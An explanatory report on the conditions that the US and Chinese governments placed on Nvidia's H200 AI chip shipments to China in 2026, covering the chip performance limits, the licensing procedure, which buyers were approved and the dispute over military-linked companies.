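# The conditions on Nvidia's AI chip shipments to China in 2026

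## What happened, and why two governments had to agree

In the summer of 2026 the American chip designer Nvidia began delivering H200 processors to Chinese technology companies under export licences from the US government. The H200 is a data-centre chip for training and running artificial intelligence models. The United States had barred its export to China until President Donald Trump reversed the policy in December 2025, and for months after that the Chinese government let almost none of the chips in. The US government restricted which chip Nvidia could sell, who could buy it, how many could be shipped, by what route and for what use, while the Chinese government decided how many chips could enter and where companies could run them. The trade stayed small, and by 17 November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping.

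### The September report and the August deliveries

The technology site BGR covered the resumption on 7 September in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026). The article correctly reported that Nvidia had sent AI chips to China "under tightly controlled terms", but it could easily give readers the wrong idea of when the chips arrived and who wanted them in Hong Kong.

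The chips arrived before September. The Financial Times broke the story on 18 August, and the next day Reuters, in *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), repeated its report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent, the internet and games company, had each received about 10,000 H200s "in recent weeks". Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, gave the same account on Engadget, but all of this coverage relies on one Financial Times report and its two unnamed sources. Fadilpasic also puts the deliveries in August, so the confusion comes mostly from the article's date.

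The August batches are the first known deliveries of significant size to named companies, but some chips had shipped earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, a US trade official told a congressional hearing in mid-July that only a very small quantity had shipped against the licences.

More importantly, the Hong Kong restriction came from Beijing and was not a term of the US licences. Fadilpasic wrote that the chips could go only as far as Hong Kong and that companies could use them only there, which looks like a licence term next to news of US licences, though Fadilpasic mentions a paragraph later that China wants the chip out of its mainland. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000 H200s. Beijing wanted the hardware kept off the mainland to support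 domestic chipmakers, and Chinese regulators told the companies they could ship to Hong Kong, which operates outside the mainland's customs border. The US rule behind the licences covered buyers located in China or Macau generally.

The Financial Times's sources said the August batches reached mainland China rather than stopping in Hong Kong. A later Reuters report, published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), cited three people who said China had let some of the chips in over recent months. So the better evidence is that small batches entered the mainland and that Beijing wanted the rest in Hong Kong. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) likewise reported that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

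### What the chip does

Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Computers process text, images or other data and keep adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output is useful. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write code, is called inference. Both consist largely of simple multiplications and additions, and a chip like the H200 can do a great many of them at once. Companies install the chips in servers, often eight in each, and connect large numbers of servers into one system.

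The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation and is not the company's best AI chip, although Fadilpasic called it that. Fortune (2025) described it as an advanced chip below the company's top product, and the newer Blackwell generation remained under US export controls. Still, Chinese alternatives had yet to match the H200's capabilities, AsiaOne reported in November 2026, and it was particularly useful for training when buyers used it with Nvidia's software.

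This usefulness makes the chip a political matter on both sides. American critics of the sales worried that AI chips would help China's military and Chinese companies catch up with American ones. Chinese officials worried that companies that could buy enough H200s would keep depending on an American supplier and buy fewer Chinese processors.

### Two permissions for one sale

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular recipient abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants licences for chips of this kind under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The exporter submits an application that describes the goods and names the final recipient, called the ultimate consignee. BIS and other reviewing agencies then approve or refuse the application. A licence doesn't oblige the exporter to ship the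 goods or the buyer to take them.

How BIS reviews an application matters nearly as much as whether the law requires a licence. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from refusal and the applicant needs an exceptional reason to change their minds. BIS can still approve the application, but few companies will spend much effort on one they expect BIS to reject. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its facts without starting from refusal, though they may still refuse it.

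In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the H200 and comparable chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau. In the rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS forecasts about 100 more licence applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when denial is no longer the default.

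To qualify for the new treatment, an applicant had to certify a list of facts about the chip, American supply, the buyer and the buyer's security, or commit to submitting the certificate before export. Otherwise, the application remained under a presumption of denial. The change also covered only exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments of the same chips from other countries, and transfers within China, stayed under the presumption of denial.

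Chinese buyers also needed their own government's approval. Tom's Hardware reported that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, had to approve every H200 purchase, and that it too decided case by case. BIS published its criteria in the Federal Register, but the NDRC's are known to outsiders only through press reports, which rely largely on unnamed people. The NDRC did not respond when Reuters asked for comment in November. Statements about Beijing's conditions are therefore less certain than statements about Washington's.

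The two sets of terms were also hard to reconcile on location. BIS eased its review only for end users in China or Macau, and kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies that wanted the chips for sites in other countries. Beijing wanted most of the chips off the mainland. A Chinese company trying to satisfy both had few places to put them, and Hong Kong, which is part of China but outside the mainland's customs border, was the obvious one. This probably helps explain why so many of the chips ended up there, though no official on either side seems to have said so.

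### From the announcement to the halt

Trump announced on Truth Social on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could ship H200 chips to China, but only to "approved customers", and that the US government would take 25 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). He added that Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, had responded favourably. The decision followed trade talks with China and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. There was already reason to doubt that it would produce many sales, because Beijing had told Chinese companies not to use American technology, according to Reuters's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025).

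The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its new rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect on 15 January. In the BIS press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

By May, Washington had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The scale of the approvals became public only on 19 November, when the chairman of a congressional committee released licensing records. They covered requests for 3.4 million AI chips and approvals for more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Those totals include chips from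 Nvidia's rival AMD, so they overstate the number of H200s. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and were labelled "Approved, not shipped". If the earliest date is right, BIS began approving sales before its rule took effect.

Very little then happened until July, when the news site The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed within weeks. But Nvidia's outlook, published on 26 August, assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China for the following quarter.

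On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department had issued another rule, covering sales to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026), but Kress is not reported to have linked the halt to it.

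Reuters called the arrangement a special licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing had negotiated. It may well have come about that way, but in practice either government could block the trade on its own. Until December 2025, the American restrictions were enough to stop it. From May to July 2026, the US allowed shipments but China mostly didn't, and almost no chips were shipped. The halt in November is harder to attribute, because a company with a valid licence can also decide for itself to stop.

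### Who imposed what

Washington imposed these conditions:

- The chip had to fall below set limits on computing power and memory speed, and had to be on sale in the United States already.
- The buyer had to be an approved customer located in China or Macau, with no military or otherwise prohibited party to the transaction.
- Exports of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the maker had shipped to American customers, and American orders came first. Each approved company reportedly had an allowance of up to 100,000 H200s.
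- The chips had to leave from the United States, although the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment.
- The US government charged a 25 percent tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China.
- The buyer could not put the chips to military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use, and had to secure the site and screen anyone using the chips over a network.

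Beijing imposed these, as far as press reports show:

- The NDRC had to approve each purchase.
- Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.
- Companies were to use the H200s for training and to favour Chinese processors for inference.
- Most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland, with Hong Kong as the place regulators offered.

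## Which chips were allowed: the performance ceiling

The January 2026 rule required a chip to fall below two limits. Its total processing performance (TPP), the US regulatory measure of computing power, had to be less than 21,000. Its total memory bandwidth, the rate at which it moves data to and from memory, had to be less than 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that met both limits. Applications for chips at or above either limit still faced a presumption of denial.

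The chip also had to be on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this to exclude designs made only for export. BIS put the requirement in the rule's summary and background but left it out of the regulatory text. For an export-only chip, the omission probably makes no difference, because the regulatory text also caps exports at half of American shipments, which for such a chip is zero. It could matter for a chip below both limits that went on sale in the United States after January 2026, because the summary excludes such a chip but the regulatory text doesn't.

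### How the rule measures computing power

BIS took its measure from an earlier rule, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third (A × B + C). The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. In practice, 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS, or TFLOPS for floating-point numbers).

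Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip performs more operations per second when the numbers are shorter and less precise, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels that advantage. For example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip contains several processing units, its TPP is the sum of theirs.

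Two rules can change the calculated TPP a lot. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest TPP. The exporter must also use the chip's speed on dense matrices (full grids of numbers). Manufacturers often advertise the faster speed that many AI chips reach by skipping some of the zeros in a suitably arranged grid.

Nvidia's specification page lists the H200 at 3,958 TFLOPS at 8 bits, a figure that assumes the chip can skip zeros. The dense speed is half that, 1,979 TFLOPS, and multiplying it by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. Using the advertised speed would give 31,664 and wrongly put the H200 far over the limit.

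The table gives the same calculation for four other chips. The specifications for the H20, an earlier Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. The MI325X figures come from AMD's data sheet, and those for its successor, the MI350X, come from an AMD brochure. The figures for the B300, the flagship of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, come from the research group Epoch AI.

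| Chip | Dense speed giving the highest TPP | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Under both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 TFLOPS at 8 bits | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 TFLOPS at 8 bits | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 TFLOPS at 8 bits | 20,919 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 TFLOPS at 4 bits | 54,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |
| AMD MI350X | 9,227.5 TFLOPS at 6 bits | 55,365 | 8,000 GB/s | No |

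The H20 is below the performance ceiling, but Nvidia designed it to stay under earlier export thresholds, so Nvidia probably couldn't export it by this route unless it had also sold the chip to American customers.

### Why memory has its own limit

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate when the numbers it needs are already available. Often they aren't, because a model's numbers are stored in separate memory, and for some work fetching them takes longer than the arithmetic.

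Training is limited mostly by computing power, because the chip processes many examples together and so does a lot of arithmetic with each number it fetches. Epoch AI divides answering queries into two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the user's whole question at once, which also takes heavy computation. The second, called decode, differs from training because the chip generates the answer piece by piece, and for each piece it must read the model's numbers from memory again, along with its stored record of the text so far.

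A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H200 can read 4,800 gigabytes a second, or the whole model about 69 times. If it has to read the whole model for each piece of text it generates, a single user can get at most about 69 pieces a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. A chip with the same memory and a tenth of the computing power could in principle come close to that speed.

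The H200 is good evidence that memory matters. It uses the same processor as the older H100, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. But its memory has 1.4 times the bandwidth and nearly twice the capacity. Nvidia reports that the H200 runs Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 1.9 times as fast as the H100 does. Part of that gain comes from capacity rather than bandwidth, because Nvidia's test used batches of 32 queries on the H200 and 8 on the H100, and larger batches need more capacity.

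A limit on TPP alone would therefore allow a chip with modest computing power and very fast memory, which would be very good at answering queries. The H20 is already close to this design, with about 15 percent of the H200's TPP and 83 percent of its memory bandwidth. The second limit stops manufacturers from making such chips with much faster memory.

BIS defined the limit to cover all bandwidth between the processor and its memory chips, whether they sit in the same package or elsewhere on the board. If the processor reaches memory over its connections to other chips, the exporter may count that traffic as interconnect bandwidth instead. Exporters had to declare interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory inside the package, but the rule capped neither. The omission is slightly surprising, given how much the H200 gained from extra memory capacity and how much large training runs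 depend on communication between chips.

### A ceiling that fits AMD's chip

The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, which is 99.6 percent of the limit. Its memory bandwidth is 6,000 GB/s against a limit of 6,500. The H200 is at about three quarters of both limits.

BIS didn't explain how it chose 21,000, but the number is the MI325X's score rounded up to the next thousand, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. BIS could have chosen 25,000 or 30,000 and let in the same chips from the table. The MI350X scores about 36,900 at 8 bits and more at 6 bits, and the B300 would score about 36,000 at 8 bits, since IFP puts its 8-bit speed at a third of its 4-bit speed.

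So officials probably chose the products first and then wrote limits to fit them. Trump had said that the H200 policy would also apply to AMD, Intel and other American companies, and a limit set just above the H200 would have excluded AMD's MI325X. The think tank memo IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* argues that the criteria for the accompanying tariff also suggest BIS had only these two chips in mind.

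Choosing the products first was not improper, but it makes the ceiling weak evidence of how much computing power officials thought China could safely have. The rule was also more generous than the debate about the H200 implied, because it allowed applications for a chip with 32 percent more computing power and 25 percent more memory bandwidth than the H200.

### The H200 in Nvidia's range

Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chips remained barred, as did the Rubin generation that followed. When Trump announced the policy, he said American customers were moving on to Blackwell and then Rubin, "neither of which are part of this deal," according to the German broadcaster DW. A scaled-down Blackwell chip for China, which the press called the B30A, would also have had trouble getting approved, because Trump had already refused it and the rule did not obviously allow for a chip designed for export.

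The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) called the rule a statement of current policy, because the administration could change it at any time and approve faster chips.

In January the press and some lawyers described the H200 as Nvidia's second most powerful chip. This overstated its rank even then, because Blackwell had more than one version, and by autumn it was out of date. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's output in 2026 would be mainly Blackwell Ultra chips, such as the B300, and Rubin. The B300 had 3.4 times the H200's TPP, or 2.3 times if both work at 8 bits, and 1.7 times its memory bandwidth.

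But a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, so cost matters too. IFP estimated that the H200 delivered about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300, and 70 percent as much 8-bit computing power per dollar. On those figures, a Chinese company could build a training supercomputer as powerful as an American one for about 50 percent more. IFP also reported that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 ran mainly on Hopper chips. That number has surely changed after a year of Blackwell shipments, but the H200 was some way from obsolete when Washington agreed to allow its sale.

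### Was the H200 too powerful to sell?

The administration's defence rested partly on the chip's age. "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security," said Kessler, the BIS under secretary, as quoted in the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The other part concerned Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Trump concluded that the sale carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance, according to one person familiar with the discussions, cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025).

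The officials may well have been right about the systems, because Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 in one. Epoch AI considers this arguably the area where Huawei competes best. But each system needs many chips, and Huawei can't make enough, mainly because of a shortage of fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, with less than 4 percent of the combined computing power of Nvidia's output.

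Critics compared individual Nvidia and Chinese chips. IFP found that the H200 had about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than the Ascend 910C, then China's best chip. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cited researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who had concluded that the 910C delivered 60 percent of the H100's performance.

Those comparisons date from 2025, and Huawei has since introduced the Ascend 950 in two versions. The table's figures for the 950 come from Epoch AI, and those for the 910C are calculated from IFP's comparison.

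| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) | about 12,000 | about 3,200 GB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (2026) | about 8,000 | 1,600 GB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (2026) | about 8,000 | 4,000 GB/s |

By the American measure, Huawei's new chips were further behind the H200 than its old one. Epoch AI still calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip, presumably because, unlike the 910C, it can calculate with 4-bit numbers. But Huawei shrank each of the processor's two pieces of silicon from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, probably because smaller pieces are easier to make without defects in Chinese factories.

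The critics had the better argument on training, where the H200 offered about twice the computing power of a 950, but their case was weaker on inference, or answering queries. The 950DT has 83 percent of the H200's memory bandwidth, the same as the H20, which Washington had already approved for export in limited quantities. The H200 gave Chinese buyers 6.7 times the H20's computing power but only 1.2 times its bandwidth. This fits Beijing's reported wish that companies use the H200 for training and Chinese processors for inference.

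Members of Congress argued about the same gap in broader terms. At a House hearing the day after BIS announced the rule, the Republican chairman, Brian Mast, warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said H200 sales would speed up China's military modernisation. Some Republicans replied that keeping China dependent on a second-tier American chip was useful, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule*. Their argument holds only if the H200 is clearly better than what China can make, so in a way they concede the critics' technical point.

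Analysts also disagree about how well specifications predict real performance. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's disadvantage is larger in use than on paper because its software is much less mature than Nvidia's. But Shan and Patel (2026), who tested the 950PR for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, called Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature and well developed" in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. DeepSeek had released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools on 30 September, and Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027.

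China's hardware was also improving while the H200 licences were in force. Chip designer Iluvatar CoreX reported that its Tiangai 300 beat the H200 on selected metrics, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). The first cluster built on Huawei's Ascend 950DT began operating in November, according to ServerNews's *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

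IFP had expected no Huawei chip to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. But in September 2026, Huawei brought the launch of its Ascend 960DT forward to early 2027, according to *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'* (Thompson, 2026). Huawei plans for the chip to have twice the performance of the 950, which would give it a TPP of about 16,000, just above the H200's.

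## Which buyers were approved, and how licences were granted

Even when a chip was below both limits, Washington had to accept the buyer. BIS published no list of acceptable companies and decided each application separately and in confidence. For most of 2026, outsiders learned the results from reporters' unnamed sources. In November, a congressional committee released the licensing records, which showed that the Commerce Department had approved sales to companies that the Pentagon calls Chinese military companies.

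### From filing to decision

To sell H200s to a Chinese company, Nvidia applies for a licence through BIS's online system. The buyer files nothing with the US government, but it must place an order before Nvidia applies. An application for AI chips must include a purchase order or an equivalent contract, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website for importers and exporters. The order may be contingent on BIS approving the licence, so the buyer risks little by signing it.

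To get case-by-case review, Nvidia also has to supply the following:

- The chip's specifications, an explanation of any changes since launch, and the number of units shipped to American customers.
- Evidence that the sale won't delay American orders, use factory capacity that American customers need, or take exports over the cap on totals.
- Confirmation that the chips are not for a military or weapons purpose, and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List or under certain sanctions.
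- A description of the buyer's physical security and of how it screens people who use the chips over a network, with a list of the remote users it expects in China and several other countries.
- Confirmation that an independent American laboratory will test every shipment.

Nvidia knows about its own chips and orders, but it depends on the buyer for much of the other information. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told applicants to get the screening procedures from the ultimate consignee, and the names of remote users from the consignee or another party who knows them. Much of what BIS learns about a buyer therefore comes from the buyer itself, through a company that wants to make the sale.

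There are two safeguards against false statements in licence applications. BIS promised to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. A false statement in an application also itself violates the export regulations, which gives Nvidia a reason to question its customers closely. The law firm ArentFox Schiff put "certification risk" in the title of its note on the rule.

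It's hard to tell how well either safeguard worked. Every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion (the chips ending up with someone other than the named recipient) as "low", according to the committee's account in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The rating probably carried almost no information, since the buyers ranged from some of China's best-known companies to firms that reporters later struggled to find. It's less likely that the two companies applied only on behalf of very safe customers.

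If a certification is missing, BIS presumes denial unless the applicant promises to supply it before export. That exception makes sense for laboratory tests, because Nvidia may not have the chips in the United States when it applies, but BIS didn't limit it to testing. Read literally, the rule lets an applicant get the easier review first and confirm later that the buyer isn't military. Nothing in the public accounts of the records suggests that anyone did this.

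Under the standing procedure for export licences, BIS reviews complete applications with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. BIS has nine days to do its initial processing and send the application to them. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and one that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.

If the departments disagree, the case goes to a committee chaired by a Commerce official, who hears the recommendations and decides. A department that loses can appeal to a more senior committee, which votes, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the president. The process should take no more than 90 days, not counting the time the applicant takes to answer questions.

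This procedure gave Commerce the advantage on the H200. The Pentagon could object to a buyer, but if Commerce overruled it, the final appeal was to Trump, who had announced the sales himself. An official with doubts about one Chinese company might reasonably have decided an appeal wasn't worth making.

### The November records

By 11 May 2026, when the records end, companies had asked to export 3,444,160 chips, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them in 21 applications. The approvals divide between the two makers as follows.

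| Maker | Applications approved | Chips approved | Average per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 17 | 579,868 | about 34,100 |
| AMD | 4 | 300,000 | 75,000 |
| Both | 21 | 879,868 | about 41,900 |

AMD accounted for a third of the approved chips, though most of the coverage was about Nvidia. If AMD's chips were all MI325Xs and Nvidia's were all H200s, AMD had about 41 percent of the approved computing power, because the MI325X is faster than the H200.

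BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked for. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, took this as a sign of a working process and said it didn't sound as if officials were approving everything "willy nilly". The ratio is weak evidence of that. BIS evidently refused some applications, since it says it gave Congress information on denials as well as approvals, but the other three quarters could also include applications still pending in May and orders that BIS had cut down. The number requested may also be inflated, because buyers who expect BIS to trim their orders have good reason to order too much when an order binds them only if a licence arrives.

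The ratio concerns quantity, but the dispute that followed was mostly about who the buyers were. The next table gives the approvals for four of the best-known companies, counting Nvidia and AMD chips together.

| Buyer | Main business | Chips approved | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | Internet services and games | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | 75,000 | 8.5% |
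| Baidu | Internet search | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | Cars | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | Various | 607,868 | 69.1% |

Tencent's figure is higher than press reports suggested. Reuters reported in May that each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 H200s, although reports in August put the limit at 100,000. If the May ceiling applied to Tencent as a group, at least 75,000 of its chips must have been AMD's. Otherwise, the reported ceiling was wrong or applied separately to each subsidiary.

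The approved buyers included internet companies, data-centre operators, carmakers, a trading firm and Tesla's Shanghai unit. Tesla, though American, needs a licence to put H200s in Shanghai because the requirement depends on where the chips are going as well as on who owns the company. Carmakers presumably wanted the chips to train driving software, which takes a lot of computing power but much less than training a leading language model. That would fit BYD's small allocation.

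### Ten companies or two dozen

Reuters reported in May that around ten companies had been approved, including the online retailer JD.com, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Approves NVIDIA H200 Sales to 10 Chinese Firms* (2026). Six months later, The New York Times counted about two dozen.

The Reuters and New York Times counts probably don't contradict each other. Reuters counted firms cleared to buy the H200, while the Times counted buyers and server assemblers together, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An assembler builds the chips into servers for someone else, so one sale can involve several approved companies. The totals also depend on whether a group such as Tencent counts as one buyer or as several subsidiaries. Reuters's sources may also not have known about the smaller firms, which attracted little attention until reporters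 went looking for their offices.

BIS seems to have kept approving buyers after 11 May. In July, Reuters reported that a unit of ZTE, the telecoms equipment maker, and two other Chinese firms were among the latest to get permission to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also described a growing group of licensed buyers that month. Neither account dates the approvals, so some may be earlier ones already in the released records.

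ZTE's presence here is surprising because BIS itself cut the company off from American suppliers in 2018, after ZTE broke the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. BIS lifted the ban a few months later, after ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion. That history doesn't disqualify a ZTE subsidiary under the January 2026 rule, but officials decide case by case, so it would probably affect their decision.

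Kessler, the BIS under secretary, said in July that the Commerce Department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status. But the committee's release only runs to 11 May, and no total has been published for approvals since then.

### What makes a buyer military

The January 2026 rule excluded military buyers by pointing to definitions elsewhere in the export regulations. Under those definitions a military end user is any of the following:

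- The national armed services (army, navy, marines, air force or coast guard), the national guard or the national police.
- A government intelligence or reconnaissance organisation.
- Any person or entity "whose actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses.

A military end use means building something into a military item, or supporting or contributing to the operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul, refurbishing, development or production of one. Military items are the weapons and equipment on the US Munitions List and the military goods on the Commerce Department's control list. Two other definitions cover the armed forces' intelligence branches and the use of military items to support them.

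The last item on the list, the one that matters for companies, makes a business a military end user only if its activities are intended to support military items. Having the army as a customer isn't enough. A company that trains guidance software for missiles is clearly a military end user, while a cloud company that sells office software to an army barracks probably isn't. Many cases in between are open to argument, such as a company that rents general computing power to a military research institute without asking how it will be used.

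The test is harder to apply to AI chips. A specialised aircraft part gives some indication of how the buyer will use it, but an H200 can train a shopping assistant one month and a drone's navigation system the next, and nobody can tell which from the hardware. BIS therefore has to rely on what it knows about the company and what the company says.

BIS itself names the companies on the Entity List. It first published the list in 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. It now also lists foreign parties that it has reasonable cause to believe are acting against American national security or foreign policy (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). If any party to an H200 sale is on the list, Nvidia can't truthfully make the certification, and the application loses its case-by-case review.

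In September 2025, BIS adopted a rule extending the Entity List to businesses at least half owned by listed companies, but in November it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. Subsidiaries of listed companies were therefore not automatically covered when officials were approving H200 sales. This may help explain why officials approved some firms that The New York Times found had ties to blacklisted companies.

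The third list is the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States, which Congress required in section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021. The Pentagon can list companies that the Chinese military owns or controls, as well as "military-civil fusion contributors" to China's defence industry. The second category is broad enough to include a company that makes nothing for the armed forces but takes part in certain state research programmes or has ties to the industry ministry. The main legal effect is that the Pentagon can't do business with the companies it lists. The list does not ban exports to them, and the January 2026 rule doesn't mention it.

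The Pentagon can list a company as a Chinese military company and the Commerce Department can still approve it as a buyer without any legal contradiction, though the two decisions may not make sense together as policy.

### Four approved buyers on the Pentagon's list

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list. BIS had approved 272,000 chips for them, 31 percent of the total.

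Chinese military companies accounted for over 30 percent of approvals. Chris McGuire, a former US official, gave this figure as their share of the chips sent to China and called it "astonishing", but the deliveries known from August were far smaller.

Some of the buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited by Inquisitr. BIS can hardly be blamed for ignoring those later listings. But the Pentagon listed Tencent, which accounts for more than half of the 272,000 chips, in January 2025, almost a year before Trump announced the policy. Tencent called its listing a mistake and said it was neither a military company nor a supplier to the military.

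BIS approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba despite a specific allegation that bore on the military end-user test. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave technical support to Chinese military operations against targets in the United States. Alibaba called the claims nonsense. If the memo was right, Alibaba would very likely be a military end user under the regulations, and Nvidia could not have certified otherwise. The government has not said whether the officials reviewing the licence disbelieved the memo, thought the support fell outside the definition, or never saw the allegation.

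There is less evidence about Baidu and BYD. The Pentagon publishes names without its evidence, and a listing on the broad "contributor" ground wouldn't establish that either company supports military items. BYD's 4,000 chips look like an ordinary purchase for a very large carmaker. Baidu's 43,000 would make a substantial training cluster, but Baidu has plenty of civilian uses for one, including its search engine, cloud business and AI models.

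The Defense Department keeps the list of Chinese military companies and is one of the departments that review export licences. In Tencent's case, then, Pentagon officials either let through a large sale to a company that their own department lists as military, or they objected and were overruled. The published accounts of the records don't report what the department recommended. That recommendation would be the best evidence of how seriously anyone reviewed these buyers.

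Critics doubt that the review was serious. McGuire said the approvals call into question "whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the agency seemed to have approved licences "with little scrutiny". Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was doing the checks needed to ensure that buyers followed the licence terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. The critics' strongest evidence is that Nvidia's applications included two much smaller companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, which had empty offices and which Mast described as suspected smuggling fronts.

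Meeks had made a legal argument earlier, in a December 2025 letter to Kessler written with Senator Elizabeth Warren. They pointed out that the Export Control Reform Act makes it American policy to restrict exports that would contribute significantly to another country's "military potential", and that the Justice Department had recently described chips like the H200 as "integral to modern military applications". On this view the chip itself is the problem, so the buyer's identity hardly matters. The position is coherent, but it is an argument against the whole policy and doesn't help in choosing between buyers.

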